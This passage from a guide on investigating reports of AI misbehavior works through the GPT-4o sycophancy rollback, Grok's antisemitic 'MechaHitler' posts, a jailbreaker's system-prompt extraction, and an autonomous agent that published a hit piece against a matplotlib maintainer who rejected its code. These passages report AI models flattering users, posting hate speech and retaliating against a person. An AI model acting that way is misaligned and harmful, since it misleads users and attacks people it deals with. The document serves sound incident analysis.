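| Monday, April 28 | The rollback starts and takes about 24 hours | Either model |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete for free users | Depends on the user's plan |

The last row comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). He hoped the rollback for paid users would finish later that day. A free user and a subscriber who compared results on Tuesday morning might therefore have been using different models.

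Someone who tried to reproduce the flattery early on Monday morning would have reached the sycophantic model with an edited system prompt. OpenAI says it made the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, so the tester might have seen little flattery before the rollback began. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, describes the rollback but omits the edit, and mentions system prompts only in a list of further steps. An investigator who relied on that statement alone would have thought Monday's rollback was the only fix, and might have taken a test that showed no flattery earlier that morning as a sign that users had exaggerated.

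Outsiders noticed the edit before OpenAI confirmed it. Willison (2025) had already written about the new prompt when OpenAI's second post revealed that it was a temporary fix. These independent observations make the date of the prompt edit the best supported in the table, apart from that of Altman's public post. The exact times of the release and rollback come only from OpenAI, though nothing in the public record contradicts them.

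The dates didn't show what had caused the flattery. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and identified changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI instead blamed training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Editing the prompt would have helped if the original prompt was the cause, but an instruction against flattery could also have helped if training was the cause, so the flattery could have decreased at the same time in either case.

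To separate the effects of training and the system prompt, OpenAI could have tested the old and new models with each of the two prompts. If the new model flattered users with both prompts and the old model with neither, training would be the cause. If only the new model with the original prompt flattered them, both would have contributed. OpenAI didn't publish this comparison, and outsiders could no longer run it after the company withdrew the new model. OpenAI's training explanation is still more credible than Pliny's, because the company knew what had changed in training and disclosed that it had overruled its testers' doubts.

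### Grok, May and July 2025

xAI's repository can't be used to check the company's account of the May incident, because xAI opened it only afterwards. The extracted prompts don't help either, since the latest of the three is ten days older than the unauthorized edit. The time of the edit and the claim that somebody bypassed the company's review process therefore come from xAI alone.

In July, outsiders could check xAI's explanation against its public prompt repository. On July 8, the @grok account, which replies to posts on X, published antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The weekend before, xAI had added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By the evening of July 8, xAI had removed the line. Anyone comparing the dates would have concluded that the line caused the messages.

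xAI's explanation at the end of that week was different. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, which added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's context. It said that ablations had identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and the other two told it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Willison found that the first of these lines had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published.

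Both accounts can be accurate, because the code could have added text that wasn't in the published prompt. An investigator who compared the model's behavior under the two published versions would have tested a line that xAI didn't blame and missed the lines that it did. Failing to reproduce the misbehavior this way would therefore not have cast doubt on the screenshots.

It is less clear whether xAI found the whole cause. The published line and the line xAI blamed are similar in spirit, and the company didn't say how often Grok misbehaved with and without each one. It also had a reason to blame an accident in old code rather than a deliberate edit made days earlier. But it disclosed the exact wording it blamed, which it could have withheld. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the published prompt for Grok 4, xAI's new model, still contained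 the politically incorrect line after a later round of fixes. This suggests that xAI didn't consider the line dangerous on its own, but doesn't show whether the company was right.

At about 6 PM Eastern time on July 8, Grok called its earlier posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. This doesn't match xAI's account, which involved added instructions. A chatbot usually has no access to its developer's deployment records, so its statement about which version misbehaved shouldn't go on the timeline as a change.

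The sequence of fixes also makes clean reruns hard to interpret. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, so it would have ended at about 3 PM Pacific time on July 8, or 6 PM Eastern. An hour later, the Grok account said xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The company also edited the published prompt that evening and later removed the outdated code. Someone who failed to provoke Grok the following week could not have known which change was responsible.

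A smaller fix that month would have been much easier to test. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and could find the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it could search for what Elon Musk had said. Willison (2025) links to xAI's edit to the prompt, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions, Musk or xAI. An outsider could remove that line, ask the same questions and count the searches for Musk's views. The surname question is harder to repeat because the search results will have changed.

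### How often a fix would follow a report by chance

A change two days after a report suggests that the developer found something, unless the company changes its product so often that a coincidence is likely. If routine changes happen at random, at an average of λ per day, the chance of at least one in t days is

P(at least one change) = 1 − e^(−λt)

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May. At that rate, the chance that one would fall within a particular four-day period is about 5%. Smaller edits are probably much more common.

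The table applies this to the four days between the Larkspur screenshot on Monday and the end of the tests on Friday. It assumes that if the company had found the problem, there was a 70% chance it released a fix in that time, on top of any routine changes. The last column is the likelihood ratio for "the company found and fixed something" against "it did not", given at least one change in those four days.

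| Routine changes | Chance of at least one in four days | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five a year | 5% | 13 |
| One a month | 12% | 6 |
| One a week | 44% | 1.9 |
| One a day | 98% | 1.0 |

The content of the change can matter more than its date. If the company edits its prompt once a week, but only one edit in fifty concerns what Larkspur claims to have done, the chance that such an edit falls in the period by coincidence is about 1%, and the ratio rises to about 60. The investigator should decide which changes would count before reading the release notes, because a vague entry such as "improved reliability" can seem relevant to almost any complaint. The investigator should also fix the length of the period in advance, because with weekly changes, extending it from four days to two weeks raises the chance of a coincidence from 44% to 86%.

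The formula assumes that reports and releases are unrelated, which is often false. Reports become more common just after a release because users try the new version and post what they find. Developers also often follow a large release with several small corrections. Grok's published prompt changed at least three times in about ten days in July 2025, but most of those edits were reactions to the scandal, so they are a poor guide to how often xAI normally edits its prompt.

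A relevant fix also doesn't prove that the reported exchange happened. A company that can't find the exchange in its logs might still respond to the report by adding a line about emails to its prompt, because that takes little effort and a viral screenshot is embarrassing.

### Fixes that destroy evidence

A fix can remove the evidence needed to explain a misbehavior. If a developer overwrites a system prompt without keeping the old one, nobody can run the comparison described above. If it also lets its logs expire, it can no longer recover the text the model received. The developer would then know only that the current system doesn't misbehave, much like the ten Larkspur testers. In July 2025, the Grok account said it was removing the offensive posts, and xAI removed the outdated code and restructured the system. These were reasonable steps to stop the harm, but they left outsiders dependent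 on the company's description of the cause.

Developers can usually preserve the evidence without delaying the fix. Before editing a prompt, they can save the complete context and replies from several affected conversations, along with the model version and filter settings. Saving only the prompt wouldn't have been enough in the Grok case, because separate code had added the instructions that xAI blamed.

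*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action. The company "shall not perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, but it does not need their permission. The incident report is normally due within 15 days after the company learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

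The article restricts investigations that alter the system, but it's unclear whether this covers a quick patch made only to stop the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule broadly and would require the company to notify the authorities of any change that could harm the assessment. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. An edit to a system prompt would probably count as a configuration change. But the guidance isn't final. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

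The rule currently has little practical effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that most of it, including Article 73, has applied since August 2, 2026. However, the provisions that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Before December 2027, the ban on alterations probably can't apply to any system. Systems already on the market when these provisions take effect will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030.

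Larkspur would probably fall outside the rule anyway. A chatbot that helps an applicant write a cover letter isn't a tool for selecting applicants, and a false claim about an email isn't a serious incident. A serious incident has to involve consequences such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. If Larkspur's developer also provided a general-purpose model with systemic risk, Article 55 would require it to track, document and report serious incidents involving that model. The Commission's description of that duty includes no ban on altering the model first.

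## Weighing the checks together

After going through the records, reruns and dates, the investigator of the Larkspur case may have a share link, a batch of clean reruns and a copy of Monday's system prompt. None of these settles the case alone, but the investigator can combine them. For each explanation, the investigator multiplies its prior probability by the probability of each result under that explanation:

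weight of A = P(A) × P(result 1 if A) × P(result 2 if A) × P(result 3 if A)

Dividing each weight by the sum of all five gives the updated probabilities. The updated odds between any two explanations equal their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio from each check.

### An invented example

The probabilities in this example are invented. The rows alternate between the investigator's current percentage for each explanation and the probability of the next result under that explanation.

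| | Silent update | Rarity | Missing context | Patched prompt | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| *A full share link opens* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Updated | 23.2% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| *0 of 50 reruns recur* | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Updated | 24.1% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| *Old prompt: 6 of 50, new prompt: 0 of 50* | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
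| Updated | 6.2% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 77.4% | 0.4% |

The share link counts only against fabrication, because a user with a genuine chat is equally likely to supply one under each of the other four explanations. The 0.05 for fabrication allows for a look-alike page that fools the investigator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hold that share links can't be faked, which would make that figure zero. Multiplying by zero would rule out fabrication whatever later evidence showed, and few checks deserve that much confidence.

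The 50 clean reruns change the probability of each explanation by at most three percentage points. A behavior that appears once in 225 runs would be absent from all 50 reruns 80% of the time, and a clean batch is about as likely under the other explanations.

The result with the old prompt changes the probabilities. If a patch had stopped the behavior, the investigator would expect a result like this only half the time, since the test may not fully recreate the app. The 0.02 probability under the other explanations mostly accounts for mistakes, such as a badly reconstructed prompt that provokes the false claim by itself. If the behavior were merely rare, chance would produce this result far less than 2% of the time, because a behavior with a rate of one in 225 would almost never appear six times in 50 runs. If the test had shown no such difference, the probability of a patch would have fallen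 only from 12% to about 6.5%.

### Changing the starting odds

Two careful people could choose different priors, so the investigator should repeat the calculation with several sets. In the last three rows, the investigator changes one prior and scales the others in proportion.

| Prior | Patch after link and reruns | Patch at the end | Fabrication at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12% | 77% | 0.4% |
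| 20% for each explanation | 25% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Patch at 5% | 6% | 62% | 0.7% |
| Patch at 2% | 2% | 39% | 1.2% |
| Fabrication at 50% | 11% | 76% | 2.4% |

After the three checks, the patch is the most likely single explanation in every row, and the probability of fabrication stays below 3% even for someone who initially thought the screenshot was probably fake. The exact probability of the patch is much less certain. Whether rarity or missing context ranks higher depends almost entirely on the priors, because none of the checks distinguishes much between them.

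The 0.02 matters as much as the priors do. With the original priors, raising it to 0.05 would put the probability of the patch explanation at 58%, and lowering it to 0.005 would put it at 93%. An investigator who tried ten reconstructed prompts and reported only the one that worked should use a much higher figure. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance of misleading, the chance that at least one did would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With the 0.5 unchanged, the probability of the patch explanation would then be about 27%.

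### When multiplying goes wrong

Simple multiplication is correct only if the checks are independent under each explanation, meaning that one result doesn't change the probability of the next. Otherwise the second probability has to take the first result into account:

P(both results if A) = P(first if A) × P(second if A and the first has occurred)

Suppose nine more testers each send Larkspur the bare prompt 50 times and also don't see the claim. The probability of fabrication should rise from 1.7% to about 2.3%, and only because 500 clean runs are evidence against a rate of one in 225. The nine new batches add no evidence against missing context. The factor of 0.9 represents a single doubt about whether the bare prompt could trigger the claim at all, and if the claim needs a comic story that nobody has pasted, all ten batches will be clean. The same applies to silent updates and patches.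 Treating the ten batches as independent checks would wrongly multiply the weight of missing context by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while leaving fabrication's weight unchanged, which would raise the probability of fabrication to 5.3%.

Reusing data can cause the same mistake. If the investigator used the original 50 clean reruns as the "new prompt" half of the last test, they would count those runs twice. Running a fresh batch avoids this.

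The table also assumes that exactly one of the five explanations is true. An investigator who suspects a combination, such as a behavior that needed an unusual context and was later patched, can add a column for it. Reserving a few percent for "something else" is also sensible, because evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The highest-scoring incident in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection is a real one-off that nobody can rerun. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, that he closed the request because the project requires a human in the loop for new code. Willison (2026) quotes the agent's public reply, which linked to a blog post accusing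 Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent later apologized and, according to Shambaugh, made no other attacks.

GitHub hosted the proposed change, the reply and the attack, and outsiders read all three within a day or so. This rules out a forged report. It is still uncertain who decided on the attack and why it happened only once.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat session.

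The best public trace is the agent's activity log on GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He published the log data, so others can check the pattern. Suppose someone gave each of the three answers a one-third chance before seeing the log. The probability of a log like this might be 0.9 if an agent was running, with or without orders, and 0.02 if a person was posing as one. The chance that a person was posing as an agent would then fall to about 1%. The log would not separate the other two answers, which would be at 49.5% each, because an owner can send a running agent one message without leaving a mark on GitHub.

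Evidence that the agent acted alone rather than on orders has to come from elsewhere. Shambaugh points out that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, and that it stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising. On the other side, the owner took six days to come forward and apologized half-heartedly. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders were more likely responsible.

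The owner came forward anonymously and described running the agent on OpenClaw as a social experiment. They wrote that they had sent it mostly short messages, such as telling it to respond to comments without asking first, and had not reviewed the post before it was published. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the clauses on either side are denials, so they probably dropped a "not". Even with the "not" restored, the denial is weak evidence. If an innocent owner would deny involvement 95% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of innocence is about 1.2.

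Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. The owner showed that they could publish on the agent's blog. This shows that they controlled the blog that day, but not what they had typed to the agent a week earlier.

The owner also shared the agent's "soul document", the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, but not to be an asshole. The agent had published a matching copy, without the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because the owner had access to the file and could publish on the same blog, so both copies may depend on one person's honesty. If an investigator gave the denial, the account of the short messages and the soul document a ratio of 2 each, multiplying them would give 8. But if the owner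 lied about one, they probably lied about the others, so the correct figure is much closer to 2.

Even if the document is genuine, nobody knows how it got its wording. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, others resemble AI writing, and the owner could not say when the line about standing down appeared. Shambaugh thinks the owner wrote some lines and the agent changed or added others.

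Shambaugh can establish what he rejected and why, but he has the same traces as everyone else for judging whether the agent acted autonomously. His 75% estimate that it did is reasonable, though it may be a little high given how much depends on the owner. He puts the chance of a human impostor at 5%, citing an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. That estimate is probably Li's, which uses only posting times and would be a poor reason to raise the 5%.

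Media coverage adds less evidence than its volume suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports, but four are Shambaugh's own posts. A fifth is an article that Ars Technica retracted because it contained quotations invented by AI. Those quotations don't cast doubt on the attack itself, which anyone could read, but the six reports are not six independent sources.

Why the agent didn't attack anyone else is harder to explain. After the backlash, the owner told it to "act more professional", which is a small-scale version of a patched prompt. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so a different model may have handled later rejections. Or the behavior may be rare, but no one has published a count of the rejections that the agent accepted without attacking anyone. The available evidence doesn't favor any of these three explanations. Telling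 them apart would require the owner's dated messages, the earlier versions of the soul document and a record of which model produced each step. No single company could supply all of that, and the AI Incident Database still describes the model as unidentified.

A replication could give some agents the published soul document and others OpenClaw's default document, reject their code, and count the hostile posts. This would test whether the published document makes such posts more likely, but not whether the owner ordered the original attack. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of the case, although Wang and colleagues found that this problem was limited in their own replications. When three models were given the opening of each replication, they named the right incident in only 12 of 108 replications.

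### Explanations that stay tied

Some pairs of explanations predict nearly the same results for every check an outsider can run. Running more of those checks won't tell the two explanations apart, but one specific record often will.

| Tied pair | Why the usual checks fail | Record that would break the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity and an undocumented patch | The report is genuine and today's reruns are clean under both | The developer's dated history of the system prompt |
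| Fabrication and lost context | The bare prompt gives nothing under both, and the user has deleted the chat | The developer's log entry for the exchange |
| Silent update and patched prompt | Reports stop around the same date under both | API replies saved before that date, without the app's prompt |
| Rarity and missing context | A small batch of clean runs fits both | The complete session log, replayed up to the reported reply |
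| An agent acting alone and one following orders | The public output is identical | The owner's messages from before the act |

In the invented example, rarity was three times as likely as a patch at first, and still 2.7 times as likely after the link and the 50 reruns. A complete prompt history with no relevant edit between the report and the reruns would nearly rule out a patch. If the history does contain such an edit, the investigator can run the old prompt. If the developer keeps no history, the question stays unresolved permanently.

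Fabrication and lost context are hardest to tell apart when no link arrives. With the same invented figures, the probability of a missing link is 0.95 if the report was fabricated and 0.4 under the other explanations. After 50 clean reruns and no link, the probability of fabrication would be 33% and that of missing context 21%. Fabrication would then be the most likely single explanation, but the report would still have a two-in-three chance of being genuine. Finding a matching log entry would settle whether the report was fabricated and would also recover the context, but failing to find one would be much less conclusive.

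### The cheapest order

If the investigator uses the right probabilities, the order of the checks doesn't affect the final percentages. It does affect the cost, and sometimes whether the evidence still exists. A sensible order for most reports is:

1. Archive the public page, ask the user for a share link, an export and the exact time, and send any request identifier to the developer. This takes minutes, and these records can vanish first.
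2. Read the changelog, the status page and the retirement dates of the models involved.
3. Send the exact reported input about 30 times, in new sessions. If the behavior recurs often, the investigator no longer needs to explain why it disappeared.
4. Restore the missing context and run it beside a matched control.
5. Run the old prompt or the old snapshot in alternation with the current one. If the provider is about to retire the snapshot, this step should come straight after the first.
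6. Test for a change of model, if somebody has a baseline from before the report.
7. Rebuild an agent's environment in full, or run thousands of repeats.

The last step costs less than it used to. After Wang and colleagues built their replications, running the whole set on a new model cost between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. Checking that each replication matches its report still takes more effort than running it.

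The investigator can stop when no remaining check is likely to change the verdict. In the invented example, once the old prompt had brought the behavior back, another 3,000 reruns of the bare prompt would be wasted, but checking the developer's prompt history would still be useful.

### Honest labels for the verdict

A verdict should treat whether the event happened and why it doesn't recur as separate questions, and include the number of runs. "Debunked" and "confirmed" are poor labels because they merge the two questions.

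| Label | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced as reported | The behavior recurs on the reported version and context, and the control is clean | Whether the posted exchange is the one that took place |
| Reproduced on a substitute | It recurs on another model or with guessed details | Whether the original system would have done it |
| Stopped by a dated change | It recurs under the old version or prompt and not under the new one | Whether other causes contributed |
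| Authentic, not reproduced | A link, a log or a third party's record confirms the event, and reruns are clean | The cause |
| Unresolved between named explanations | The checks leave two or more explanations close together | Whatever the missing record would show |
| Not testable | The model has gone, or something blocked the test | Everything the test was meant to measure |
| Fabricated | Positive evidence of forgery, such as a format the system could not have produced | Whether the model does the same thing on other days |

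Clean reruns alone never justify the last label.

People often count a replication that could not be tested as one in which the misbehavior did not recur. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on their replications, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident condition of 30 of them, and a setup error removed 15 more. In the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12% of incident sessions. Counting the 30 blocked replications as harmless would have lowered that to roughly 8%, although the model never had a chance to act in them.

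The invented Larkspur case would get the label "stopped by a dated change", with a probability of about 77% and a note that other reasonable priors give 39% to 89%. The matplotlib attack is "authentic, not reproduced" as an event, and its cause is "unresolved", though an agent acting alone is more likely than one following orders.

### What a report should contain

Much of this work would be unnecessary if reports included the details that Wang and colleagues found missing, such as the model version and the last tool output before the harm. They also advise distrusting the agent's own account, which suggests adding a field to reports for evidence from outside the system.

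*FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition, based partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others about flaw reports, suggests that a report should include the conditions that produced the behavior and the rule or expectation it broke, which screenshots usually lack. If the rule or expectation is missing, a developer may reply that the system worked as intended.

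| Field | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Exact time and time zone of the exchange | Updates and patches from everything else |
| Product, plan, country and app version | Different configurations under one name |
| Model identifier and request identifier | A silent update from rarity, and fabrication from a genuine exchange |
| Whole conversation, as a link where possible | Fabrication and missing context from the rest |
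| Custom instructions, memory and attached files | Missing context from rarity |
| For an agent, the framework, system prompt, turn limit and last tool outputs | Missing context from rarity, and orders from independent action |
| Evidence outside the system, such as a sent email or a deleted file | A harmful act from a false claim about one |
| Number of attempts, including those where nothing happened | Rarity from a common behavior |
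| The rule or expectation that the behavior broke | A misbehavior from an intended feature |
| Everyone who has received the report | Independent reports from copies of one |

Few users will fill in ten fields to report a problem with a cover letter. If they fill in only two, the share link and the exact time are the most useful, because the developer can use them to look up most of the others while it still has the logs.

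The last field deals with a problem that *FLARE-AI* describes. Even experienced researchers struggle to find out where to send a report, and the organizations that receive one don't share it with others by default, so reporters have to contact each one themselves. Several companies and databases can therefore receive reports of the same incident that look like separate complaints. An investigator who doesn't know this may count them as independent evidence.
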